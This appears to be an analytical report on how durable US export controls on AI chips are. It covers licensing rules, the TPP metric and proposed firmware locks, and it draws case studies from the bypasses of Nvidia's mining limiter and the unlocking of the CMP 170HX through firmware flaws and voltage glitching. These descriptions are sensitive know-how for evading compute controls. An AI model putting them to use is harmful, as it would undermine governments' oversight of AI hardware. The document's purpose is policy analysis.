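# Can export controls on AI chips be enforced for long? Mining limiters, cut-down chips, smuggling and proposed locks

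## What the controls restrict and where they can fail

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI processors to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS justified the first of these rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by citing China's military modernisation, including its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to defence use.

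BIS issued that rule on 7 October 2022 and revised it in October 2023. In April 2025 the government extended the licence requirement to another chip from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia received the notice on 9 April, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced looser terms for some sales to China, and BIS put them into a rule the next month. The latest rule, on access to chips in foreign data centres, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

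BIS decides on a licence before the chip ships. The chip then runs for years, and its user may want to do what the licence forbids. How long the restrictions hold depends partly on law and partly on the chip's design.

### Accelerators and licences

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or used to train AI models (adjust their internal numbers using large amounts of data) and to run them afterwards. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, uses the term for the high-performance chips that advanced AI applications rely on. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same calculation on many numbers at once and were originally made to draw video-game images. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100. At launch, NVIDIA (2022) described it as having 80 billion transistors on an 814-square-millimetre die (a single piece of silicon), with only a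 small part of the chip still able to handle graphics.

One H100 is of little use for building a leading model. It has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take thirteen of them. Training needs far more memory, as well as an enormous number of calculations, so developers divide the job among accelerators linked by very fast connections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the largest training runs at hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and one of Nvidia's launch projections for the H100 assumed 8,000. An evader with a dozen chips can run models and do research, but competing at the frontier requires getting around the controls on thousands of chips.

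An export licence is permission to send stated goods to a stated recipient. BIS and other agencies review each exporter's application under a published standard. "Presumption of denial" means that they refuse unless the applicant gives them strong reason not to. "Case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters seeking case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China to supply the chip's specifications, the number of units already shipped to American customers, the recipient's procedures for screening its own customers, and a list of people in eight named places who will use the chips remotely.

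The requirement also follows the buyer's nationality. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to sell to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in a third country. BIS can also require a licence when someone resells a chip from one foreign country to another, or passes it on within a country. These rules give BIS broad legal reach, but Ansari points out that the controls assume an ability to verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect detours through third countries and stop barred companies from renting equivalent computing power, and that they provide none of these.

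### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a number to separate restricted chips from ordinary ones. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that number is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these steps make up most of the arithmetic in AI. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

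Nvidia lists the H100's speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the nominal speed. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion. Multiplied by 8, this gives a TPP of 15,832. The result is the same at 16 bits, because the bit length doubles but the chip runs half as fast. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's newer B200 at about 36,000 and its B300 at about 54,000. One B300 therefore equals 3.4 H100s, so analysts often add up mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents".

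TPP alone would leave a gap. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100 design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could wire the four together again. BIS closes this gap with a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres, counting only logic dies made with advanced, non-planar transistors. The H100 has a performance density of 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4, and each quarter would have the same. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls under the strictest category if its density reaches 5.92, so all four quarters would need a licence. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs more than about 811 square millimetres of silicon to stay out of that category, which is nearly the area of an H100 for less than a third of the performance. A lower tier of the rule also covers many chips with lower performance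 density.

Both measures are incomplete. TPP is a theoretical peak that leaves out how fast a chip reads its memory and exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and real AI work depends heavily on both. Below a TPP of 4,800, the entry covers only chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, so the same silicon can fall inside or outside the rule depending on how the company sells it. Because the threshold is published, companies can also lawfully design chips that fall just below it.

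### Limits inside the hardware

People use "hardware-level control" to mean either a rule about which hardware a company may sell, like the controls just described, or a limit built into the hardware that slows or stops the chip under certain conditions. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms classes both as enforcement, but it rates export controls as something governments can apply today and off-switches embedded in AI chips as still needing research and development.

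Sales rules depend on exporters, customs officers and courts, so they fail when somebody lies to them or avoids them. A limit built into the chip works without an official nearby, but it fails if somebody modifies the chip or its software. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for supplementing the sales rules with built-in limits, partly because these might let the government restrict particular users instead of whole countries.

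How well a built-in limit resists tampering depends heavily on where the manufacturer puts it. The weakest place is the driver, the software on the host computer that lets programs use the chip, because the owner controls that computer and can alter or replace its software. Once one person publishes a working change, others can use it for free.

Limits are harder to remove from firmware, the low-level software stored with the chip that starts it and controls its functions. Manufacturers sign firmware cryptographically, and the chip will not load a version with a bad signature. To remove a limit, an owner needs the manufacturer's secret signing key, a flaw in the signature check, or an older signed version that lacks the limit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, therefore lists protection against reverting to older versions among the features a firmware lock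 requires. Firmware is attractive for policy because a manufacturer can change it without redesigning the chip, an advantage that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites. Firmware and drivers are not fully separate, since Nvidia typically bundles some of its chips' firmware with driver releases, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes.

A fuse is a one-time setting burned into the chip that permanently enables or disables a function. New software cannot restore a blown fuse; someone would have to physically alter each chip. Chip makers routinely switch off parts of a design to sell it as several products or to salvage dies with small defects. Nvidia's full H100 design has 144 processing units, while the main server version has 132 and the plug-in card 114. But the protection also depends on the mechanism that reads the fuse. If firmware reads the setting and then decides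 what to turn off, an attacker can target the firmware instead.

The last option is for the manufacturer to leave the circuitry out. The owner then has nothing to unlock and can only add parts or buy more chips. This is the most secure option but the least flexible, because the manufacturer has to produce a separate design and cannot relax the limit later for a customer who obtains a licence.

### Secure boot and attestation

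Firmware limits depend on two security functions that recent AI chips already have. One is secure boot, a chain of start-up checks in which each piece of firmware runs only after a component that the system already trusts has verified it. On the Nvidia chips that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examines, the chain begins with a separate controller and permanent code inside the chip. Both check the firmware of one small processor, and the driver instructs that processor to start the next one only after it has started securely itself. As a result, only verified firmware and software can initialise the H100, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025).

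Attestation lets a remote server confirm that it is dealing with a genuine chip running approved software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines it as a process in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, with a signature that traces back to the manufacturer. On the H100, the chain of trust goes back to keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip at the factory. Attestation alone does not show where the chip is or who is using it.

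Nvidia offers these functions to companies that run confidential work on rented machines and want to hide their data from the machine's operator. Export enforcement would instead use them to restrict the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as he likes to tamper with it. CNAS warns that commercial versions are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

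### Three ways round

Someone who wants restricted computing power can alter a chip, move it, or use it from a distance.

Alteration means removing a limit from a chip, or rebuilding a product that was legal to buy into a more capable one. It works against built-in limits and against rules that depend on a product's specifications. Diversion means sending a chip to a buyer or country other than the one on the export papers. The chip doesn't need to be modified, and a purely legal control offers no further protection once it has arrived. A built-in limit might still work if it checked the chip's location or required a new licence.

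Remote use can get around checks on the chip itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. The chip can be at the location listed in its papers and running approved firmware, so it would pass both a location check and an attestation check. To stop this, a regulator has to know who the data centre's customers are.

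National Law Review lists slightly different routes: renting, diversion, and having a foreign factory make chips of Chinese design. The factory route adds to China's total chip supply but has little bearing on whether limits on American chips last after the chips are sold.

The routes also substitute for one another. Even an unbreakable lock does little if renting the same chip abroad is easy and cheap, and tighter rental rules make smuggling more attractive.

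### A test of durability

Advocates of built-in limits accept that they will be imperfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents firmware measures as a way to lower the expected number of smuggled chips that work. Ansari thinks tamper-proof hardware is too much to ask, and that the right standard, as in nuclear inspection, is hardware on which tampering leaves visible traces. One successful evasion therefore does not prove that a control has failed. From here on, enforcement counts as durable if evasion stays costly and hard to repeat at scale for as long as the chip matters. Three quantities help to judge durability.

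The first thing to measure is the time until someone finds a way around the control that other people can repeat. That time should be compared with how long a chip stays worth stealing, since newer chips can do the same work for less money. Using benchmarks from April 2026, Nvidia puts the cost of running one language model at about $0.09 per million tokens (fragments of text) on an H100 and about $0.02 on the newer B200. A lock that holds for three years may cover most of that period, though older chips in large numbers keep some value. BIS has treated even a few months as significant. It defended the short notice it gave in 2022 on the ground that six months' warning would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

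The more chips an evader processes, the more the cost per extra chip matters relative to the cost of developing the method. If a method costs F to develop and c to apply to each chip, evading the control on n chips costs F/n + c per chip. In an invented example, a software break that costs $1 million to find and nothing to copy works out at $100 a chip for 10,000 chips, and less for larger numbers. If every chip also needs $5,000 of laboratory work, the cost per chip never drops below $5,000. Petrie relies on this difference when he argues that physical attacks on a firmware lock might need expensive equipment and be difficult to apply reliably to thousands of chips. His argument comes from an initial analysis, and nobody had tested it on such a lock at that scale. The same formula applies to other ways of evading the controls. For a smuggler, c is the middlemen's premium plus the risk of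 seizure, and for a renter it is whatever the data centre charges above the normal price.

The share of the restricted supply that leaks is best measured in H100-equivalents, so that a few new chips can be compared fairly with many old ones. Even a small percentage can be a lot of computing. One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, more than the 8,000 Nvidia assumed in the projection above. Evaders hide what they buy, so any figure for the share is an estimate. It also depends on whether the estimator divides by all the chips a company sold or by all the computing power in China.

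## Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

Nvidia has already tried to control what people do with chips they own. In February 2021, it began selling gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed at mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency. The limiter was unrelated to export law, and its attackers were mostly miners and mining-software companies. But Nvidia protected it with signed firmware, driver checks and probably fuses, the same tools a lock on AI chips would rely on. Owners could also work on the cards at home for as long as they liked.

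### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Until September 2022, Ethereum depended on miners to add transactions to its ledger. Their computers ran guesses through a hash function, which scrambles numbers unpredictably, until one gave a result below a set target. Guessing was the only method, so a miner's share of the rewards depended on how many guesses, or hashes, the machines made per second. A fast gaming card made about 100 million (100 megahashes per second, or MH/s).

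In early 2021 mining paid so well that miners bought gaming cards in bulk during a chip shortage. The consulting firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought 25% of the graphics cards shipped in the first quarter, about 700,000 cards worth some $500 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021*. The firm compared the number of cards sold per new PC with the normal trend and attributed the difference to mining. The method is rough because gamers who upgrade an old PC also buy a card without buying a computer.

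Nvidia profited from miners, but their demand rose and fell with cryptocurrency prices. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) found that mining had driven much of the growth in Nvidia's gaming revenue during its 2018 fiscal year and that the company had failed to tell investors this. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 gaming card went on sale, Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling announced the limiter in a blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). He wrote that the aim was to get the cards to gamers. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since the same post launched a separate line of cards for miners.

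### How the limiter worked

The limiter had to recognise that a card was mining Ethereum and then slow it down. Wuebbling wrote that the RTX 3060's drivers detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Nvidia did not say which attributes. The algorithm, Ethash, constantly reads small pieces of a multi-gigabyte data set from scattered places in the card's memory. Games don't usually do this, so a driver could have used the pattern to detect mining.

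The drivers also seem to have checked how the owner had installed the card. A gaming PC usually has one card in a full-width slot with a monitor attached, whereas a mining rig has many cards on narrow connections, most of them without a monitor. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, concluded from miners' attempts to get round the limiter that Nvidia was looking for both narrow connections and missing monitors.

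Nvidia was confident that owners could not remove the limit. Bryan Del Rizzo, one of its public relations executives, wrote on Twitter that it was "not just a driver thing" and that a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the card's start-up firmware). The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) quotes him and Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert who thought a bypass would require Nvidia's private signing key and therefore an insider. Both described what it would take to install an altered driver or BIOS, but did not consider whether a miner could change only the mining program.

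### A false alarm and a real mistake

On 10 March 2021, two weeks after the launch, an anonymous Twitter account wrongly suggested that Chinese miners had beaten the limiter, posting a screenshot of RTX 3060 cards running at 45 MH/s. Gaming and cryptocurrency sites repeated the story within hours. The cards in the screenshot were mining Conflux, a smaller currency that the limiter did not cover, and the same account later posted a chart of RTX 3060s held to 25 MH/s. None of the Chinese miners and pool operators The Block spoke to had seen a working bypass.

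A real bypass appeared within days, and it came from Nvidia. The company had released a preview driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme, but the driver lacked part of the limiter. Two German hardware sites found that the RTX 3060 mined Ethereum at full speed with it. Smith (2021) reported on 16 March, in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, that Nvidia had withdrawn the driver and said that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

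Nvidia could not undo the mistake by withdrawing the driver. The cards accepted it because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and it had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it and share it. Every earlier driver that supported the RTX 3060 had contained the limiter, so this was the first unrestricted version owners could go back to. Smith estimated the profit from an unthrottled card at around $5 a day.

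The driver still left some of the protection in place. It ran only on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux. One user reached 46 MH/s, but according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked*, the trick seemed to need a single card in a full-width slot with a monitor connected, and nobody had made it work in a full mining rig. But by the end of April, according to Vortez's *Crypto Throttling Returns To NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30-Series*, miners had workarounds for several cards in one machine.

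### The second version

Miners who already owned cards had no reason to install a newer driver, so Nvidia could restore the limiter only on cards it had not yet shipped. On 29 April 2021 it released driver 466.27 and announced that RTX 3060s shipping from mid-May would require that version or later.

Nvidia did not explain how the new cards would enforce this. Smith's educated guess was that Nvidia would blow one or more fuses in the chip so that it rejected older BIOS versions. The new BIOS would then reject older drivers, and the new driver would apply the limit. The firmware lock that Petrie proposes for AI chips needs the same protection against older versions. Nvidia added this protection only after a mistake had shown why it mattered, and took about two months to get it into new cards.

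On 18 May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which would start shipping later that month. Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that Nvidia's partners, which build the finished cards, would label them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, because the same models had originally gone on sale without the limiter. The limiter did not apply to cards people had already bought or to the RTX 3090, Nvidia's most expensive gaming card of that generation.

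The second version of the limiter worked better than the first. The testing site Expreview found that an older RTX 3060 started mining at 40 MH/s and slowed only after a while, whereas the revised card ran at about 21 MH/s from the start. The RTX 3080 Ti, which had the limiter from launch, mined at 58 MH/s. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Lite Hash Rate* reports these results and adds that the revised RTX 3060 was no slower in games. In the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021, more than 80% of the current-generation gaming GPUs Nvidia shipped had the limiter, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* (2021).

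### Staying under the threshold

The first lasting bypass of the limiter's second version worked on both Windows and Linux without removing the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a mid-August 2021 update to NBMiner, a mining program, raised limited cards from 50% of their full Ethereum speed to between 68% and 70%. In its release note, *NBMiner v39.0*, the developer NebuTech warned users that aiming for a higher speed made the card more likely to lock and slow down sharply.

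That warning suggests that the limiter was still running and that NBMiner kept the card's activity just below the level that would trigger it. If so, the weak point was Nvidia's definition of what mining looked like, and nobody had to forge a signature, modify firmware or break the secure handshake.

Other developers found a use for the remaining 30%. The program T-Rex let a card mine a second currency at the same time as Ethereum, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. Criminals also exploited miners' demand for a complete unlock by passing off malware as one.

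### The data theft and the full unlock

On 23 February 2022 Nvidia discovered that intruders had broken into its network. It confirmed that they had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022). A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had about a terabyte of data. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter from all its cards of that generation, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware files if the company refused. It also offered for sale what it described as a working bypass of the limiter's second version.

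Nvidia did not give in. The group then leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. It also leaked an archive of over 400,000 files, most of them source code. The group does not appear to have published the bypass before police arrested several suspected members.

On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program restored 100% of Ethereum mining speed on most limited cards. The Polish site Benchmark.pl measured an RTX 3080 Ti at 117 MH/s, up from 85–88 MH/s, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The earlier speed almost certainly included a partial bypass, since Expreview had measured only 58 MH/s on the same model a year before. By these measurements, the card ran at about half speed with the limiter intact, about three quarters with a partial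 bypass, and full speed with QuickMiner. Tom's Hardware tested its own RTX 3080 Ti with milder settings and measured a rise from 77 to about 109 MH/s.

According to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. It is therefore unclear whether the stolen source code helped.

QuickMiner ran only on Windows at first. It did not work on the RTX 3050 or a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, two cards that Nvidia had released in early 2022 with a third version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware found that the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 was still limited to about 65 MH/s. Twelve days later NiceHash released an update that brought both cards to 90% of full speed, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported on 19 May.

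By then mining was much less profitable. Even an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti earned only about $3.50 a day, and Tom's Hardware calculated that a buyer would need nearly a year to recover the card's price. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining. The following month Nvidia released drivers without the limiter and did not mention the change in its release notes. Users noticed when an RTX 3080 Ti mined at 112–113 MH/s with no bypass installed, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*. The circuits had been intact all along, so an ordinary driver update restored their full speed.

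### How quickly it fell

Whether the limiter fell quickly depends on the version, and on how complete a bypass has to be before it counts.

| Version | Cards | On sale from | Bypass | Date | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 | Nvidia's own driver: full speed, at first only for single cards on Windows | Mid-March 2021 | Under 3 weeks |
| Second | Revised RTX 3060, then most of the range | Mid to late May 2021 | NBMiner: 68–70% | Mid-August 2021 | About 3 months |
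| Second | As above | As above | NiceHash: 100% | 7 May 2022 | Just under a year |
| Third | RTX 3050, RTX 3080 12 GB | January 2022 | NiceHash: 90% | 19 May 2022 | About 4 months |

The figure of under three weeks is an accurate measure of how long Nvidia went without making a mistake. In late April, after the leak, Smith still judged that the limiter had "largely held up", because the other checks had kept working. Outsiders took almost six months from the first launch to produce a lasting partial bypass and more than fourteen months to produce a full one. The third version lasted much less time, perhaps because NiceHash could reuse what it had learned from the second.

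Ethereum mining continued for less than nineteen months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, and no software fully unlocked the limiter for about the first three quarters of that time. This is a respectable result if the test is whether a lock outlasts the value of what it protects, but Nvidia was lucky that mining ended so soon after the unlock. Ethereum's developers had planned their switch away from mining for reasons unrelated to graphics cards, and without it miners would have had years to use the unlocked cards.

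AI chips will not lose their value on a fixed date in this way. In April 2026, four years after announcing the H100, Nvidia was still publishing the cost of running current models on it. A lock that lasted fourteen months would leave such a chip unprotected for most of its working life.

### Whether it deterred miners

NiceHash said that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all". PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* summarises PCMag interviews in which individual miners agreed. One called the limiter pointless. Another, Tim Tarshis, had bought nearly 30 limited RTX 3060s because they were easier to find, and had since recovered 70–74% of their speed. A third was using his limited cards to mine a different currency.

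These statements come from a skewed sample. NiceHash earns its money from mining, and all three men were miners who had stayed in the business. The article would not have included anyone who decided against buying a half-speed card. The third miner also said that he had bought limited cards because resellers had already taken the unrestricted ones, which suggests that the limiter did affect what buyers wanted, even if it did not stop him.

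The loss of output is easier to estimate. Suppose a miner started using a second-version card on 1 June 2021, installed each bypass on the day it appeared, and stopped when Ethereum mining ended. The card would have run at 50% for 75 days, at 70% for 265 days and at 100% for 131 days. Over the whole period, it would have computed 75% as many hashes as an unrestricted card. The loss of income was probably larger, because Ethereum's price was at half its peak when the full unlock arrived, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. Mining a second currency would have recovered part of the lost income.

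A miner could lose half of a card's earnings and still make money. If a card costs $600 and earns $5 a day, it pays for itself in four months. At $2.50 a day it takes eight months, which is unattractive but may still be worthwhile for someone who expects the currency to rise or plans to resell the card. In effect, the limiter lowered the price miners could afford. While gaming cards were scarce and mining profits were high, many miners could evidently still afford the cards.

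It is unknown whether more cards reached gamers as a result. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in August 2021 that mining's share of gaming revenue was "difficult to quantify", according to the call transcript in StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. She also said mining had become less profitable than the company expected, so a fall in miners' purchases that summer would not have proved the limiter was working.

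### What carries over to AI chips

The limiter had a harder task than most proposed export locks. It had to recognise mining from a pattern of activity, which the owner could change, whereas a check of identity only has to establish whether a signature is valid. Nvidia also had to avoid slowing down games by mistake, which limited how sensitive it could make the detector, and NBMiner exploited this. An export lock can avoid having to recognise workloads. The licences Petrie proposes, for example, would switch a whole chip on or off regardless of what it was computing.

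Recognizing the workload does matter for more selective rules, such as one that let a customer run AI models but not train large ones. Researchers now assume that the user will try to hide training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) considers both a tenant who rents chips from a cloud company and an owner who controls all the software on them, and notes that both must still use the energy that training requires. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests its detector on training runs that an operator had slowed down, which is close to what NBMiner appears to have done, or mixed with decoy work. It also sets the detector's threshold so that genuine non-training work is never mistaken for training. Nvidia had to make the same concession to gamers.

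The economics of the bypasses apply more directly to AI chips. NebuTech and NiceHash each did the difficult work once, and then every owner of a suitable card could download the result. The cost per extra card, c in the formula F/n + c, was therefore close to zero. It would also be close to zero for any flaw in firmware that thousands of AI chips share, even if the lock checked identity and each chip had its own secret key. Petrie's hope that attackers would need laboratory work on every chip depends on the firmware having no such flaw.

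Slowing a chip down may hurt AI developers more than it hurt miners. A mining card works alone, so a miner could make up for half-speed cards by buying twice as many, or about 1.4 times as many once NBMiner had restored 70% of full speed. If one card locked up, the others kept running. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, and a single slow chip can hold up the rest. So a bypass that occasionally triggers the limiter would be much less useful for training than it was for mining.

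On the other hand, attackers would have more reason to try to break a lock on AI chips. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a gaming card costs hundreds or a few thousand, and the attackers could include a government. The thieves of 2022 attacked Nvidia itself instead of the cards, then tried both to extort the company into removing the limiter and to sell a way around it. A manufacturer that held the signing keys for every restricted AI chip would be a far more valuable target.

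Nvidia's accidental release also shows how hard it is to repair a lock after the sale. The company corrected its mistake in two months because it could revise a chip it was already mass-producing, but the correction reached only new cards. A flaw that required new circuitry would take much longer to fix. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI accelerators take even longer to replace the old ones. In the meantime, owners of the older chips could decline to update them, as the miners did, unless the chips needed something from the manufacturer to keep running.

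## Other processors sold with features switched off

The mining limiter slowed a card only while it mined Ethereum. More often, chip makers switch off part of a processor for all software, so that they can sell one design at several prices. Owners have undone such limits in drivers, motherboard firmware, a chip's signed firmware and even fuses. One failed almost as soon as the product went on sale, and another held for more than five years.

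### A data-centre chip sold to miners

The most powerful of Nvidia's mining cards, the CMP 170HX, went on sale on 1 September 2021 for $4,299, according to TechPowerUp. It uses the same die as the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre accelerator before the H100. Ethereum mining needs fast memory, so Nvidia left the memory speed almost intact, at 1,493 gigabytes a second against the A100's 1,555. It reduced nearly everything else, leaving the card with 70 active processing units to the A100's 108, memory of 8 or 10 gigabytes instead of 40 or 80, and a link to the host computer that carried less than one gigabyte a second.

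Nvidia also slowed down the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c in a single step and rounds the result once. BIS counts this same multiply-accumulate step in its TPP formula. AI models mostly multiply matrices, and each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products, so a chip that is slow at this step is slow at nearly all AI work. The change did not affect mining, which uses whole-number arithmetic.

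In October 2023, the hardware blogger niconiconi measured the slowdown in *All GB/s without FLOPS*. With fused multiply-adds, the card performed 394 billion 32-bit operations a second, about one thirty-second of what its cores should deliver and less than a gaming card from 15 years earlier.

But a program can also multiply and add in two ordinary instructions, and Nvidia had not slowed those. The card's 4,480 cores run at up to 1.41 billion cycles a second, so they can carry out 6.3 trillion single operations a second. niconiconi measured 6.25 trillion, 16 times the throttled speed. That is about half the chip's theoretical peak, because each multiply-add now takes two instructions.

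niconiconi changed two lines of a fluid simulation program and made it run more than three times as fast, reaching 90% of its speed on an A100. Memory access mostly limits the program's speed, so half-speed arithmetic hardly mattered. Few other programs were as easy to change. Many come already compiled, standard libraries use the fused instruction heavily, and replacing it means rounding twice instead of once, which can alter a result.

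Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tried the workaround on a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The most heavily compressed version of the model read prompts, a task that depends mainly on arithmetic, at 231% of its original speed. The uncompressed versions gained nothing. Even with the workaround, the card read prompts at only 14–45% of the speed Xing expected from scaling down an A100. It did better at generating text, which depends more on memory speed, with the compressed versions reaching 50–78% of the expected rate.

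PyTorch, the software framework most AI researchers use, reached only about 6.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the card, whereas niconiconi had measured around 42 trillion with a different test program. Xing thought adapting PyTorch would require extensive changes to its code. After two years, owners had a workaround that made the card usable for small models but not for serious AI development.

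### The mining card unlocked

In 2023, niconiconi saw no prospect of removing the limits themselves, because Nvidia signs the card's firmware. But in June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a flaw in the chip's security coprocessor, and other developers used it to build a free program, CMP Unlocker. The program unlocks memory that was already in the package. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that it raised the card's usable memory from 8 to 64 gigabytes without any change to the hardware.

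In July 2026, someone rented eight unlocked cards and measured how much performance had been restored. The results appear in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum. 32-bit arithmetic was back at its full 12.6 trillion operations a second. In PyTorch, 16-bit arithmetic reached 162.7 trillion, about 26 times Xing's figure. Only 8-bit arithmetic was still badly restricted. Together, the eight cards ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, at 30 tokens a second.

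The unlock raised second-hand prices for the cards. The Russian article *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (2026) reported on 8 August that still-locked cards had risen from $100–200 to $1,500–2,200. By November they cost $2,500–3,000, while an 80-gigabyte A100 could cost $20,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. The unlocking program was free, but people who already owned the cards got much of the gain.

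The software could not undo the limits Nvidia had set with fuses, which kept many processing units off and restricted the link to the host. In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate got past these too, with a physical attack that disturbs the card's power supply. Of the ten cards she examined, nine had 80 gigabytes of working memory and one had 64. The unlocked cards had 120 to 126 working units, more than a new A100. Her claim to have beaten the A100's speed rests on one benchmark, which did not use the circuits that do most AI arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. She had also not got the fast link between cards fully working.

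Although a blown fuse is permanent, Kate found that blowing more fuses on this chip could relax a restriction. In a sound design, blowing more fuses would only restrict the chip further. She reported the flaw to Nvidia before publishing, but the company can do little about cards it has already sold.

Exporting the A100 to China has required a licence since 2022, but in 2023 the mining card was selling there second-hand for $400 to $500. A Chinese buyer could therefore get something close to a restricted chip without a smuggler. The supply is modest, though. Xing estimated that Nvidia sold between 12,000 and 37,000 of the cards worldwide, by dividing its mining-processor revenue by typical prices and guessing each model's share. Based on the July measurements, about six software-unlocked cards match one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Unlocking every card in the world would therefore provide some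 2,000 to 6,000 H100-equivalents, and their links would be too slow for large training runs.

By October 2026 developers had also used the firmware flaw to remove a half-speed limit on certain AI calculations from three generations of Nvidia gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. The peak speed of an RTX 4090 doubled, but one owner's matrix calculations sped up by only 12–34%, and chatbots on the cards generated text no faster. One of the developers said the method did not work on the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and B200.

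### Intel's instructions that came back

Intel's 12th-generation desktop processors, code-named Alder Lake, combine fast cores with smaller, more efficient ones. Only the fast cores contain circuits for AVX-512, a set of instructions that work on 512 bits at once, enough for sixteen 32-bit numbers. Intel disabled the instructions on the whole processor to keep it stable and told reviewers that it would fuse them off.

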